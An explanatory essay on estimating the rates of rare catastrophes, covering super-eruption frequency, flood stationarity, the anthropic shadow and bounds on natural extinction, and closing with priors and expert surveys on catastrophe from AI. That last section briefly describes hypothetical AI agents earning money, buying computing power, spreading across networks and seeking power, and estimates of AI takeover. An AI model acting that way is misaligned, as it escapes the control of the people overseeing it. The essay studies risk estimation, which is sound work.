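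Rougier and colleagues looked for the date before which the record of each size of eruption thins out. They plotted the running total of eruptions against time, which would give a straight line if eruptions came at a steady rate and geologists had found them all. The lines bend where the older records become patchy, so the team dropped everything before the bend. That left little more than the last 2,000 years for most sizes, but the full 100,000 years of the study for eruptions of at least magnitude 7.5.

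They also had to deal with careless rounding. Suspiciously many eruptions had whole-number magnitudes. In 163 cases somebody had converted a value from an older scale by using the bottom of its range, so that a 6, which can mean anything from 6.0 to 6.9, became 6.0. Other volcanologists had probably rounded to the nearest whole number. This rounding matters because a shift of a few tenths can move an eruption into another size class, and the top classes contain very few eruptions.

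### From common eruptions to rare ones

Even 100,000 years contain few very large eruptions, so volcanologists also use smaller ones. They plot a magnitude–frequency curve, which shows how often eruptions exceed each magnitude, and extend it to sizes they have rarely or never observed.

Rougier and colleagues estimate that an eruption of at least magnitude 5 happens every 14 years on average, one of at least magnitude 6 every 110 years, and one of at least magnitude 7 every 1,200 years. The average interval therefore grows by a factor of about 9 with each step in magnitude. If it grows by 9 again, super-eruptions, which are magnitude 8 or more, happen about every 11,000 years. But the factor itself rose from about 8 in the first step to 11 in the second. If it keeps rising in the same proportion, super-eruptions happen about every 18,000 years.

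At magnitude 9, these two ways of continuing the series give about 100,000 and 380,000 years. Both fit the smaller eruptions reasonably well, but their estimates diverge more the further they go beyond the data. Researchers who study solar storms have the same difficulty. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites a physicist who compared estimates for a storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 and could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

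Rougier and colleagues fitted a curved line and estimated the average gap between super-eruptions at 17,000 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 5,200 to 48,000. The previous estimate was far longer. In *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004) counted 42 eruptions of magnitude 8 or more in the last 36 million years, and their rates correspond to a gap of 45,000 to 714,000 years.

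| Estimate | Main evidence | Average gap | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Known super-eruptions over 36 million years | 45,000–714,000 years | 0.01–0.2% |
| Rougier and colleagues | Eruptions of many sizes within the last 100,000 years | 17,000 years (5,200–48,000) | 0.6% (0.2–1.9%) |

The two ranges barely overlap, partly because erosion and burial have hidden many older deposits. Mason and colleagues described the lower of their rates as a minimum. The 36 million years they studied also included two long bursts of large eruptions, so the average rate may not apply today.

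Rougier and colleagues avoid both problems by using a much shorter period, but their estimate then relies heavily on the curve. They had only four known eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of the number expected from the curve. They concluded that geologists had perhaps eight more to find from the last 100,000 years, or fewer if some eruptions recorded at lower magnitudes belonged in this class. That may be right, since the records for the lower classes are plainly incomplete, but the estimate then depends on eruptions nobody has found.

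Ice cores provide a partial check on eruption rates estimated from deposits on land. Large eruptions put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and some of it settles on Antarctica as sulphate. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (2023), Wolff, Burke and colleagues counted 678 sulphate peaks large enough to suggest an eruption of roughly magnitude 6.5 or more. That is 3.4 per thousand years, within the range of 1.6 to 4.3 that Rougier and colleagues had estimated from the land deposits.

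For magnitude 7 and above, the agreement is less certain. Wolff and colleagues report 0.78 eruptions per thousand years, close to Rougier and colleagues' 0.8. But they also report only 75 peaks of that size in 200,000 years, or 0.38 per thousand years, which is just below Rougier and colleagues' range of 0.48 to 1.47. Antarctic ice misses some northern eruptions, perhaps a fifth of the largest, but that would not account for the whole difference.

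The ice core can't show how often super-eruptions happen, because the amount of sulphate in it is a poor guide to an eruption's size. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 73,000 years ago had a magnitude of 9.1, the largest known in the last 100,000 years. Yet the biggest sulphate peak that could be Toba's is only the sixteenth largest in the core.

Researchers still quote the 2018 figure, sometimes alongside a different estimate. A 2025 news release from the University of St Andrews gives a gap of about 17,000 years and a chance "as low as 0.12%" for the next century. These can't come from the same steady rate, because a gap of 17,000 years implies a chance of about 0.6 per cent a century. A chance of 0.12 per cent would imply a gap of about 83,000 years.

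The average gap between super-eruptions doesn't show when the next one is due. In a blog post from the University of Bristol's Cabot Institute, Rougier points out that 20,000 years without a super-eruption don't make one overdue, because "Nature is not that regular." If super-eruptions happen at random, once every 17,000 years on average, about 31 per cent of the gaps between them will be longer than 20,000 years, and the chance of one in the next century is the same however long ago the last one was.

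### Where the curve stops

A magnitude–frequency curve can predict events that are physically impossible. If the gap between eruptions grew by a factor of 9 with each step up in magnitude, an explosive eruption of magnitude 11 would happen about every 9 million years, or roughly seven times since the end of the Cretaceous. Each would need some 400,000 cubic kilometres of magma. The largest known reservoir of melt in the crust, under the Andes, may hold a little over 100,000, and most of that is trapped in a mush of crystals that a single eruption could not empty.

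Rougier and colleagues therefore cut their curve off at magnitude 9.3. The largest explosive eruption they considered well established, which produced the Fish Canyon Tuff in Colorado about 28 million years ago, reached 9.2. Other cut-offs had no noticeable effect on the curve below magnitude 8.5, so the choice hardly matters for smaller super-eruptions, but it would matter a great deal for estimating the chance of another eruption as large as Fish Canyon.

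The curve can also understate the risk, because it reflects only the causes of the events used to draw it, and the largest events may have a different cause. Suppose one cause produces events of a certain size every 100 million years and another produces them every million years. If the second cause produces no small events, a curve based on small events will leave it out and understate the risk by a factor of about a hundred.

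In 1958, an earthquake shook a mass of rock into Lituya Bay, Alaska, and the resulting wave stripped trees from a slope up to 524 metres above sea level. The 2011 tsunami in Japan, which followed one of the most powerful earthquakes ever measured, reached about 40 metres. Nobody extrapolating from ordinary earthquake tsunamis would have expected a wave like the one in Alaska, just as the Alvarez team would not have inferred an asteroid from a list of eruptions.

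Volcanologists disagree about whether super-eruptions have a separate mechanism. Deligne, Coles and Sparks fitted a curve to eruptions from roughly the last 10,000 years. The curve worked up to magnitude 7 but failed beyond magnitude 8, because it implied a maximum size much smaller than known eruptions, such as the one that produced the Fish Canyon Tuff. The three researchers suggested that eruptions above magnitude 7 work differently from smaller ones.

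Sparks also worked on the 2018 paper, which fits a single smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes. He and his colleagues argue that a worldwide curve combines many volcanoes, so a kink in the curve for one kind of volcano should disappear in the total. This argument is persuasive if the kinks occur at different sizes, but if most volcanoes capable of a super-eruption change their behaviour near magnitude 7, the combined curve would still have the kink. The team accepts that smaller eruptions would then be the wrong evidence to use, and the 17,000-year figure would lose much of its support.

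### When the rate itself changes

All of these calculations assume stationarity, a constant probability of an event per year. The assumption looks sound for large eruptions over the last 200,000 years but is much more doubtful for rivers. For eruptions, Wolff and colleagues found that the running total of sulphate peaks climbs in nearly a straight line and did not speed up when the great ice sheets melted.

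Engineers decide how high to build a flood wall by fitting a curve to past floods and reading off the size of flood that has, say, a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. This method assumes stationarity, meaning that the chance of a flood of a given size doesn't change over time. In 2008 Paul Milly of the US Geological Survey and six colleagues wrote in *Science* that "stationarity is dead" as a default assumption for such work. Planners already knew how to adjust for some of the effects of dams, drains and buildings on rivers. But a warmer atmosphere carries more water vapour, which changes how much rain falls and where. Climate models had reproduced the worldwide pattern of past changes in streamflow fairly well, and they projected larger changes within the lifetime of dams then being built.

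One of the seven, the hydrologist Zbigniew Kundzewicz, says in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management* that treating the past as the key to the future "has lost much of its value for water management", a conclusion that sounds like a reply to Lyell.

Assuming that floods will stay as frequent as they were can seriously understate the risk. A wall built for a once-a-century flood has about a 39 per cent chance of being overtopped within 50 years if the rate of such floods stays constant. If the rate climbs steadily from one flood per century to three over the same 50 years, the chance rises to about 63 per cent.

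Yet floods that large are too rare to reveal the change as it happens. Over those 50 years, a constant rate would produce half a flood on average, and the rising rate would produce one. If exactly one flood comes, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rising rate is only about 1.2. Milly and his co-authors conceded that attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency had given unclear results, so their case rested more on physics and models than on counts of great floods.

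Several hydrologists objected. *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* calls the announcement "premature". *Risks from dismissing stationarity* argues that nobody had yet verified the recent projections, and that long records contain many local trends that later reverse. A river may rise for 30 years as part of a slow natural swing, and an engineer who assumes the rise will continue will design for larger floods than the river will produce.

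Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) also object, in *Stationarity is undead*, that a model with a changing rate needs extra parameters, which can't be estimated precisely from a short record. The added uncertainty may outweigh the improvement. They recommend keeping stationary models for practical design and reporting the models' uncertainty honestly, including the possibility that wet or dry spells persist for a long time.

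In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) would let a model's rate change only where somebody can say how the river has changed. If engineers know how much of a valley people have paved over, and when, they can add that to the model and reduce its uncertainty. If they don't know, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would rather treat the valley's characteristics as random. This is sensible advice about the past, but too strict about the future. A planner may have good physical grounds to expect heavier rain without knowing exactly how much heavier, and could compare several plausible rates instead of choosing between one precise trend and none.

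In *On critiques of "Stationarity is dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) listed where they agreed with their critics and where they still disagreed. Practice has changed slowly. According to the UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges still relied on stationarity. Mean sea level, whose rise is steady enough to measure directly, was the only quantity that engineers did not routinely treat as stationary.

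A change in the rate also reduces the number of quiet years that count. If a river has not topped a wall in 200 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a chance of 10/210, or about 5 per cent, for the next decade. But if builders paved over much of the valley 20 years ago, rain now runs off it faster, and only the last 20 years show how the river behaves now. The formula then gives 10/30, or 33 per cent. That is probably too high, because the older floods are still evidence about the valley's storms. An engineer who knows how much faster the water now runs off can recalculate those floods for the paved valley and keep most of the 200 years.

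## Catastrophes that would leave no observers

Anyone who estimates a catastrophe's rate from its absence in the record assumes that people would have noticed it if it had happened. That assumption fails for a catastrophe that would have killed all humans or their ancestors, because nobody would be left to notice it. The resulting bias is an example of an observation selection effect.

The Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković thinks this bias has made the Earth's past look safer than it was. In *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* (2008), he also blames uniformitarianism for lulling much of the scientific community into "a false sense of security". His example is an asteroid 20 kilometres across. He argues that geologists will never find evidence that one hit the Earth in the last million years, however hard they search, because they wouldn't be here to search if it had. An asteroid of that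 size could still hit in the future.

His criticism of uniformitarianism is fair only when applied to uniformity of rate, which many geologists never accepted. The selection effect doesn't depend on uniformitarianism, since a catastrophist wouldn't find the crater either.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the effect. The "shadow" covers catastrophes so severe and so recent that nobody could be alive today to discover them.

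Suppose that a giant eruption had probability *P* of happening during some period in the past, and that such an eruption kills all observers, or their ancestors, with probability *Q*. (The paper uses *Q* for the chance of survival instead.) Observers exist today if there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there was one and they survived it, which has probability *P*(1 − *Q*). Adding these gives 1 − *PQ*, so by Bayes' rule

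$$P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{observers exist}) = \frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

In the paper's example, the probability of an eruption, *P*, is 50 per cent, and an eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on 50 of those. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

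| Chance that an eruption kills everyone (*Q*) | Surviving planets with an eruption in their past | True probability (50%) divided by that share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50.5 |

As *Q* approaches 1, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past falls to zero, and the ratio in the last column grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

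Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth or set off vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing either. Ćirković and colleagues object, by the same reasoning, that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

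They also see a possible sign of the shadow in a chart of known craters on Earth, which shows no very large recent ones. This is weak evidence because very large impacts are rare. If they happen on average once in 100 million years, the chance of none in the last 10 million is about 90 per cent even without a shadow.

Selection could also make the past look more violent than usual. The impact that killed the dinosaurs may have given mammals their opportunity, and Ćirković accepts in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) that observers may need some catastrophes in their past to evolve. Such observers would then find those catastrophes even if most planets had fewer.

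### Why survival may still be evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. Thomas points out that the formula predicts what survivors will find in their past from a known *P*, whereas real survivors know what they have found and want to estimate *P*. If they simply multiply the frequency they observe by 5.5, they ignore the evidence about *P* that their survival already provides.

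Suppose that there have been *n* periods, each with the same chance *P* of an eruption, and that geologists find *k* eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of this record is

$$\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}(1-Q)^k$$

The last factor is the chance that none of the *k* eruptions killed everyone. It doesn't contain *P*, so it cancels when a geologist compares two possible values of *P*. The rest is the formula for *k* heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression when they extend their model to a series of disasters. If every value of *P* is equally likely beforehand, the estimate of *P* is Laplace's, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), whatever the value of *Q*.

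Suppose a geologist finds one eruption in 11 periods, knows that *Q* is 90 per cent, and compares a high risk of 1/2 per period with a low risk of 1/11. Survival through all 11 periods is about 281 times more probable at the low risk. Given survival, a record of one eruption is about 3.9 times more probable at the high risk. Together, survival and the record favour the low risk by 281 divided by 3.9, or about 72 to 1. One head in 11 coin tosses would give exactly the same ratio when comparing a 1/11 chance of heads with a 1/2 chance.

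Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues attend to the 3.9 and neglect the 281. He calls this a form of base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Toby Crisford had made a similar objection in a 2022 forum post, *Against anthropic shadow*.

If every eruption kills all observers, survivors already know that there have been none, and they learn nothing more by checking the rocks. Their survival is still evidence of a low risk, because the chance of surviving *n* periods is (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *P* is the chance of an eruption in each period, and this is much higher when *P* is small.

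Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is in no danger. She learns how many eruptions the Earth has had and that life survived them all. She could have found a dead planet, so she can treat life's survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should make one value of *P* more probable than another.

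### Evidence about who one is

How much survival tells us depends on how the survivors were chosen. Thomas describes a researcher who looks for 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, then notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet. He would have learned a lot if he had picked the same people at random when they were young and they had all reached 100.

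Whether our own survival resembles the first case or the second depends on how people should treat self-locating evidence, meaning evidence about who they are and when they live. Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper in a forum post of the same title, and a commenter named Trammell worked through a small example. The risk of extinction at the end of the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability, and the world lasts at most two periods. Somebody alive in the second period wants to know the chance that the risk was 1/2. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives

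$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 36\%$$

Philosophers have two well-known rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also give more weight to worlds with more observers. Trammell found that both rules give 36 per cent here. A person would have to take the period they live in as given, and consider only worlds where somebody is alive in that period, to keep the answer at 50 per cent and so preserve the shadow. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses this rule.

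Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added a second planet. The self-sampling assumption then gave 38.5 per cent and the self-indication assumption 35.7 per cent, so survival was still evidence of low risk under both. Finnveden thought a real shadow might return if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of their civilisation, but he considered this restriction strange and found no argument for it in the 2010 paper.

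Thomas relies on neither assumption. He holds that people who know who they are should ordinarily match their confidence to known chances, so someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads 50 per cent. If people instead matched the chances before learning who they were, learning their identity would favour worlds with fewer people, and even Jill's case would need a different analysis. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on how many people will exist as a result of the toss. He expects others to dispute this, but it is easier to accept than a rule that prevents people from learning anything from their survival.

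### A limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>, the same formula that applies to any other event missing from a record.

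They compared each possible rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year. Survival for 200,000 years is about ten times less probable at a rate of 1 in 87,000 than at that low rate, and about a million times less probable at 1 in 14,000. They therefore consider it nearly certain that the annual risk is below 1 in 14,000, and likely that it is below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

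| Start of the record | Years of survival | Annual rate ten times less compatible with survival | Annual rate a million times less compatible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

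The longer records give tighter limits, but only if modern humans face about the same risk as their ancestors did. The limits are also based on likelihood ratios, which have to be combined with a prior to give probabilities. If a high rate seemed very likely beforehand, it can still seem likely after a ratio of ten against it, but a ratio of a million would make it improbable unless it had seemed almost certain.

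Humans may have needed a long time to develop the language, writing and science required to study their own past. If so, any species that got that far would find a long history of survival behind it. To test for this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built four models of when such observers arise. In the first, observers arise through a single chance event that is equally likely at any time. In the second, the event becomes more likely as time passes. In the third, several events must happen in sequence. In the fourth, observers always take the same amount of time to arise.

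The first model hardly changed the result. Even if observers usually take billions of years to arrive, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises by less than a factor of two. If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that produced scientists would have to do so unusually early, and those scientists would find a history much shorter than our 200,000 years.

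The fixed-time model removes this possibility. If science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist will find at least that much history, so on this analysis its length is not evidence about the risk. The second and third models give similar results if they make early science almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a strict timetable implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is *e*<sup>−20</sup>, or about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humans could have been that lucky should also accept that science could have started early by luck. Human development also doesn't seem to follow a fixed timetable. People in parts of Africa were making advanced tools and art as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western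 Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

Thomas thinks no correction was necessary. The four models take it as given that humans became observers, and measure only what their long history adds to that. But humans could become observers only by surviving, so the fact that they did is also evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes all the evidence, he recovers the original limits, even with a fixed timetable. The limits therefore fail only for someone who rejects his argument and also believes that science could hardly have developed much earlier.

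### Records that the bias spares

Other species provide a check, because most of them could have died out without preventing human observers from existing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates for mammals of at most 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, or about one in 560,000 years. Human species and their close relatives typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures all correspond to annual extinction rates well below 1 in 87,000.

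Eruptions that did not kill everyone also help show how deadly super-eruptions are. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, as Rougier and colleagues estimated, modern humans have lived through about 12. If each had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. Ćirković and colleagues agree that disasters people have often survived are unlikely to be extremely deadly.

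They nevertheless say the Toba eruption nearly drove humans extinct and may have left only about 1,000 people alive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later evidence against such a severe decline. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no genetic sign of a population collapse at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

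Researchers can study asteroid impacts on the Moon, where they would not have killed anyone on Earth and where craters erode far more slowly than on Earth. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought that scientists could not yet date enough lunar craters precisely, and that most of the large ones came from an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article from The Conversation, reports that the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the Moon's history of impacts to put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. This is far lower than the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, so he was presumably counting only much larger asteroids. Astronomers can also avoid the bias by searching directly for dangerous asteroids and by watching other galaxies to estimate how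 often stars explode.

Vacuum decay is harder to check, because it would destroy the Moon as well. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) used the ages of planets instead. If such events were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on a planet that formed early, before one had struck, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. By Thomas's account, this put the average gap between such events at 2.5 billion years or more, with 95 per cent confidence. He argues that Tegmark and Bostrom could simply have used the 13.7 billion years without such an event, which gives a stronger limit of about 4.5 billion years.

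### What the limit covers

The limit of 1 in 14,000 a year covers natural causes of extinction that are no more dangerous now than they have been, on average, throughout human existence. It includes causes that nobody has identified, provided they were acting all along. It would not cover a natural danger that had increased tenfold in the last century, because 200,000 years of survival would barely reflect the change. It also does not cover human-made causes, which our ancestors did not face.

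## A prior for catastrophe from AI

Some researchers count artificial intelligence (AI) among the human-made dangers that could cause human extinction. AI has never caused a worldwide catastrophe, so anyone estimating the probability of one has to start from a prior. People's priors differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Three different outcomes

People often argue about the probability of "doom" without defining it. Forecasters usually define mass death as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive, or about 830 million, within five years. Extinction means that nobody survives. Lasting loss of human control means that people may survive, but can no longer decide what happens to their societies and cannot regain that power.

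Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. If 7,000 survivors could rebuild a population, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of people to end the species. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually accurate record) gave AI a 2.13 per cent chance of causing mass death by 2100 but only a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction.

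Loss of control might not kill anyone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", though its headline is about extinction.

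The outcomes also overlap. An AI system that killed everyone would have both caused mass death and ended human control, so adding the three probabilities would count some futures more than once.

### Old records and a new cause

Humans would have survived the last 200,000 years even if AI were certain to kill everyone within the next decade. That survival record is equally probable whether AI is deadly or harmless, so its likelihood ratio is one.

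The record of AI itself is very short. Chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. If they had posed a 5 per cent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving the next four years would still have been 81 per cent. The systems of 2022 were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the early years may not be a good guide to the risk now.

Novelty alone doesn't make the risk high, though. Printing, electricity and antibiotics were all new once. Somebody who says only that AI is unprecedented has given no more reason to expect extinction than great prosperity. Similarly, a strange deposit is little evidence for an unknown process until a geologist describes that process. To argue for a high risk, a person has to explain how AI would cause the catastrophe.

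The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the opposite mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, and that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. Alexander thought Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he wrote, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to feel safe.

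We also can't list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of their killing us is 1 per cent. The items need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the probability by adding more. But Alexander also suggests that we should give a statement a probability of 50 per cent if we are totally uncertain about it, which has a similar flaw. A person could be totally uncertain about "the aliens will kill us", "they will trade with us" and "they will ignore us", but these can't all have a probability of 50 per cent if only one can be true. Alexander's own estimate of 33 per cent for extinction from AI therefore needs a supporting argument, as he accepts.

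### How often catastrophes have happened

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and compared each death toll with the world's population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than a decade, which implies about a 2 per cent chance of such an event each year. For deadlier events, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so events that kill 10 per cent have about a 0.2 per cent chance each year, or happen about once in 500 years.

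If the same pattern continued up to extinction, an event that killed everyone would happen about once in 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance that humans would have survived the past 200,000 years is *e*⁻⁴⁰. The comparison is rough because the societies of the last 500 years differ from those of the Stone Age, but it suggests that the curve drops steeply somewhere between mass death and extinction. Steinhardt's figures are therefore a reasonable starting point for mass death but a poor one for extinction.

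He also points out that none of the many technologies people have developed since 1500 caused a catastrophe by his definition. Being a new technology therefore can't raise AI's risk far above the historical rate. He looks instead for properties that AI shares with the things that did cause catastrophes.

Steinhardt found a few recurring drivers of disasters. Some disasters, such as climate changes, were large from the start. Epidemics and invasive species grew by reproducing among victims that had no defences. Wars and overhunting came from groups that coordinated to gain land, food or power. AI programs can copy themselves and adapt to new data, and they might coordinate or seek power, so Steinhardt concluded that AI resembles several of these drivers.

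His account of extinct animals gives a reason for caution about this conclusion. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator that eats nearly all its prey starves. Humans could wipe out large mammals partly because they had other food. By the same reasoning, an AI system that relies on people to run power stations and make computer chips would destroy itself if it wiped them out. That protection would weaken if machines took over those jobs.

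### Reference classes for AI

An estimate of the risk from AI could start from inventions, species, natural disasters or several other reference classes, and these can give very different answers. Alexander counted about a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which has killed humanity, and this suggests a risk near zero. But he also counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. People online call trading competing reference classes like this "reference class tennis".

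Neither figure is as reliable as it looks. The inventions include many that nobody had reason to fear. In the second class, some older species probably evolved into the newer ones, which Steinhardt would hesitate to call a catastrophe. Neanderthals also left some DNA in people alive today.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) was an early attempt to combine many reference classes. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that surpass humans. These are his fifty-year figures for the classes relevant to extinction.

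| Reference class | What he estimated | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A newly intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

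He also looked at defective products, such as recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, but a faulty car part does far less harm than a catastrophe.

The figures for inventions come from a relative of Laplace's rule. With his prior, the estimate after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions is

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

Counting seven past inventions as threatening gives a prior of about 6 per cent, and counting 80 gives about 0.6 per cent, which is roughly his range. The prior therefore depends almost entirely on how many inventions someone considers threatening. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses surely belong on the list, but it is less clear whether dynamite does.

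The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For newly intelligent species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7 per cent, but the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few high values, is 0.5 per cent.

Freitas-Groff got a probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 of anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 per cent. He called the work rough and told readers not to treat it as the final word. The width of the range shows how little the choice of a reference class settles. He noted that the estimate rises the more it relies on what humans have done to other animals.

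His figures for control are higher, from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. They are estimates of the expected share of today's human resources that AI would control, based on comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments and companies control. An expected share of 20 per cent could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of these resources, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling them all. Of these two outcomes, only full control would clearly be a catastrophe. His figures support the view that AI is more likely to gain great power than to kill everyone, but they aren't probabilities of a lasting loss of human control.

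### What experts estimated

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

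Another version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, but the median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. The respondents were evidently reacting to the wording as well as the risk. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If he meant the 2023 survey, he chose the higher of the two answers and left out that the question also covered disempowerment.

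Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the threat existed. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not a main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. When organisers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer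 was around 50 per cent.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question, which was how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the median answers for 2100 as 5 per cent among AI experts and 2.4 per cent among superforecasters.

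Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) breaks down the experts' answers by how fast AI improves. If AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 per cent. In this fast scenario, the median for a catastrophe of this size from any cause is 15 per cent. Steinhardt's historical rate, which makes no allowance for AI, gives almost the same total, about 14 per cent by 2100. The experts must therefore think that wars, famines and epidemics are less dangerous now than they have been on average since 1500, or that Steinhardt's rate is too high.

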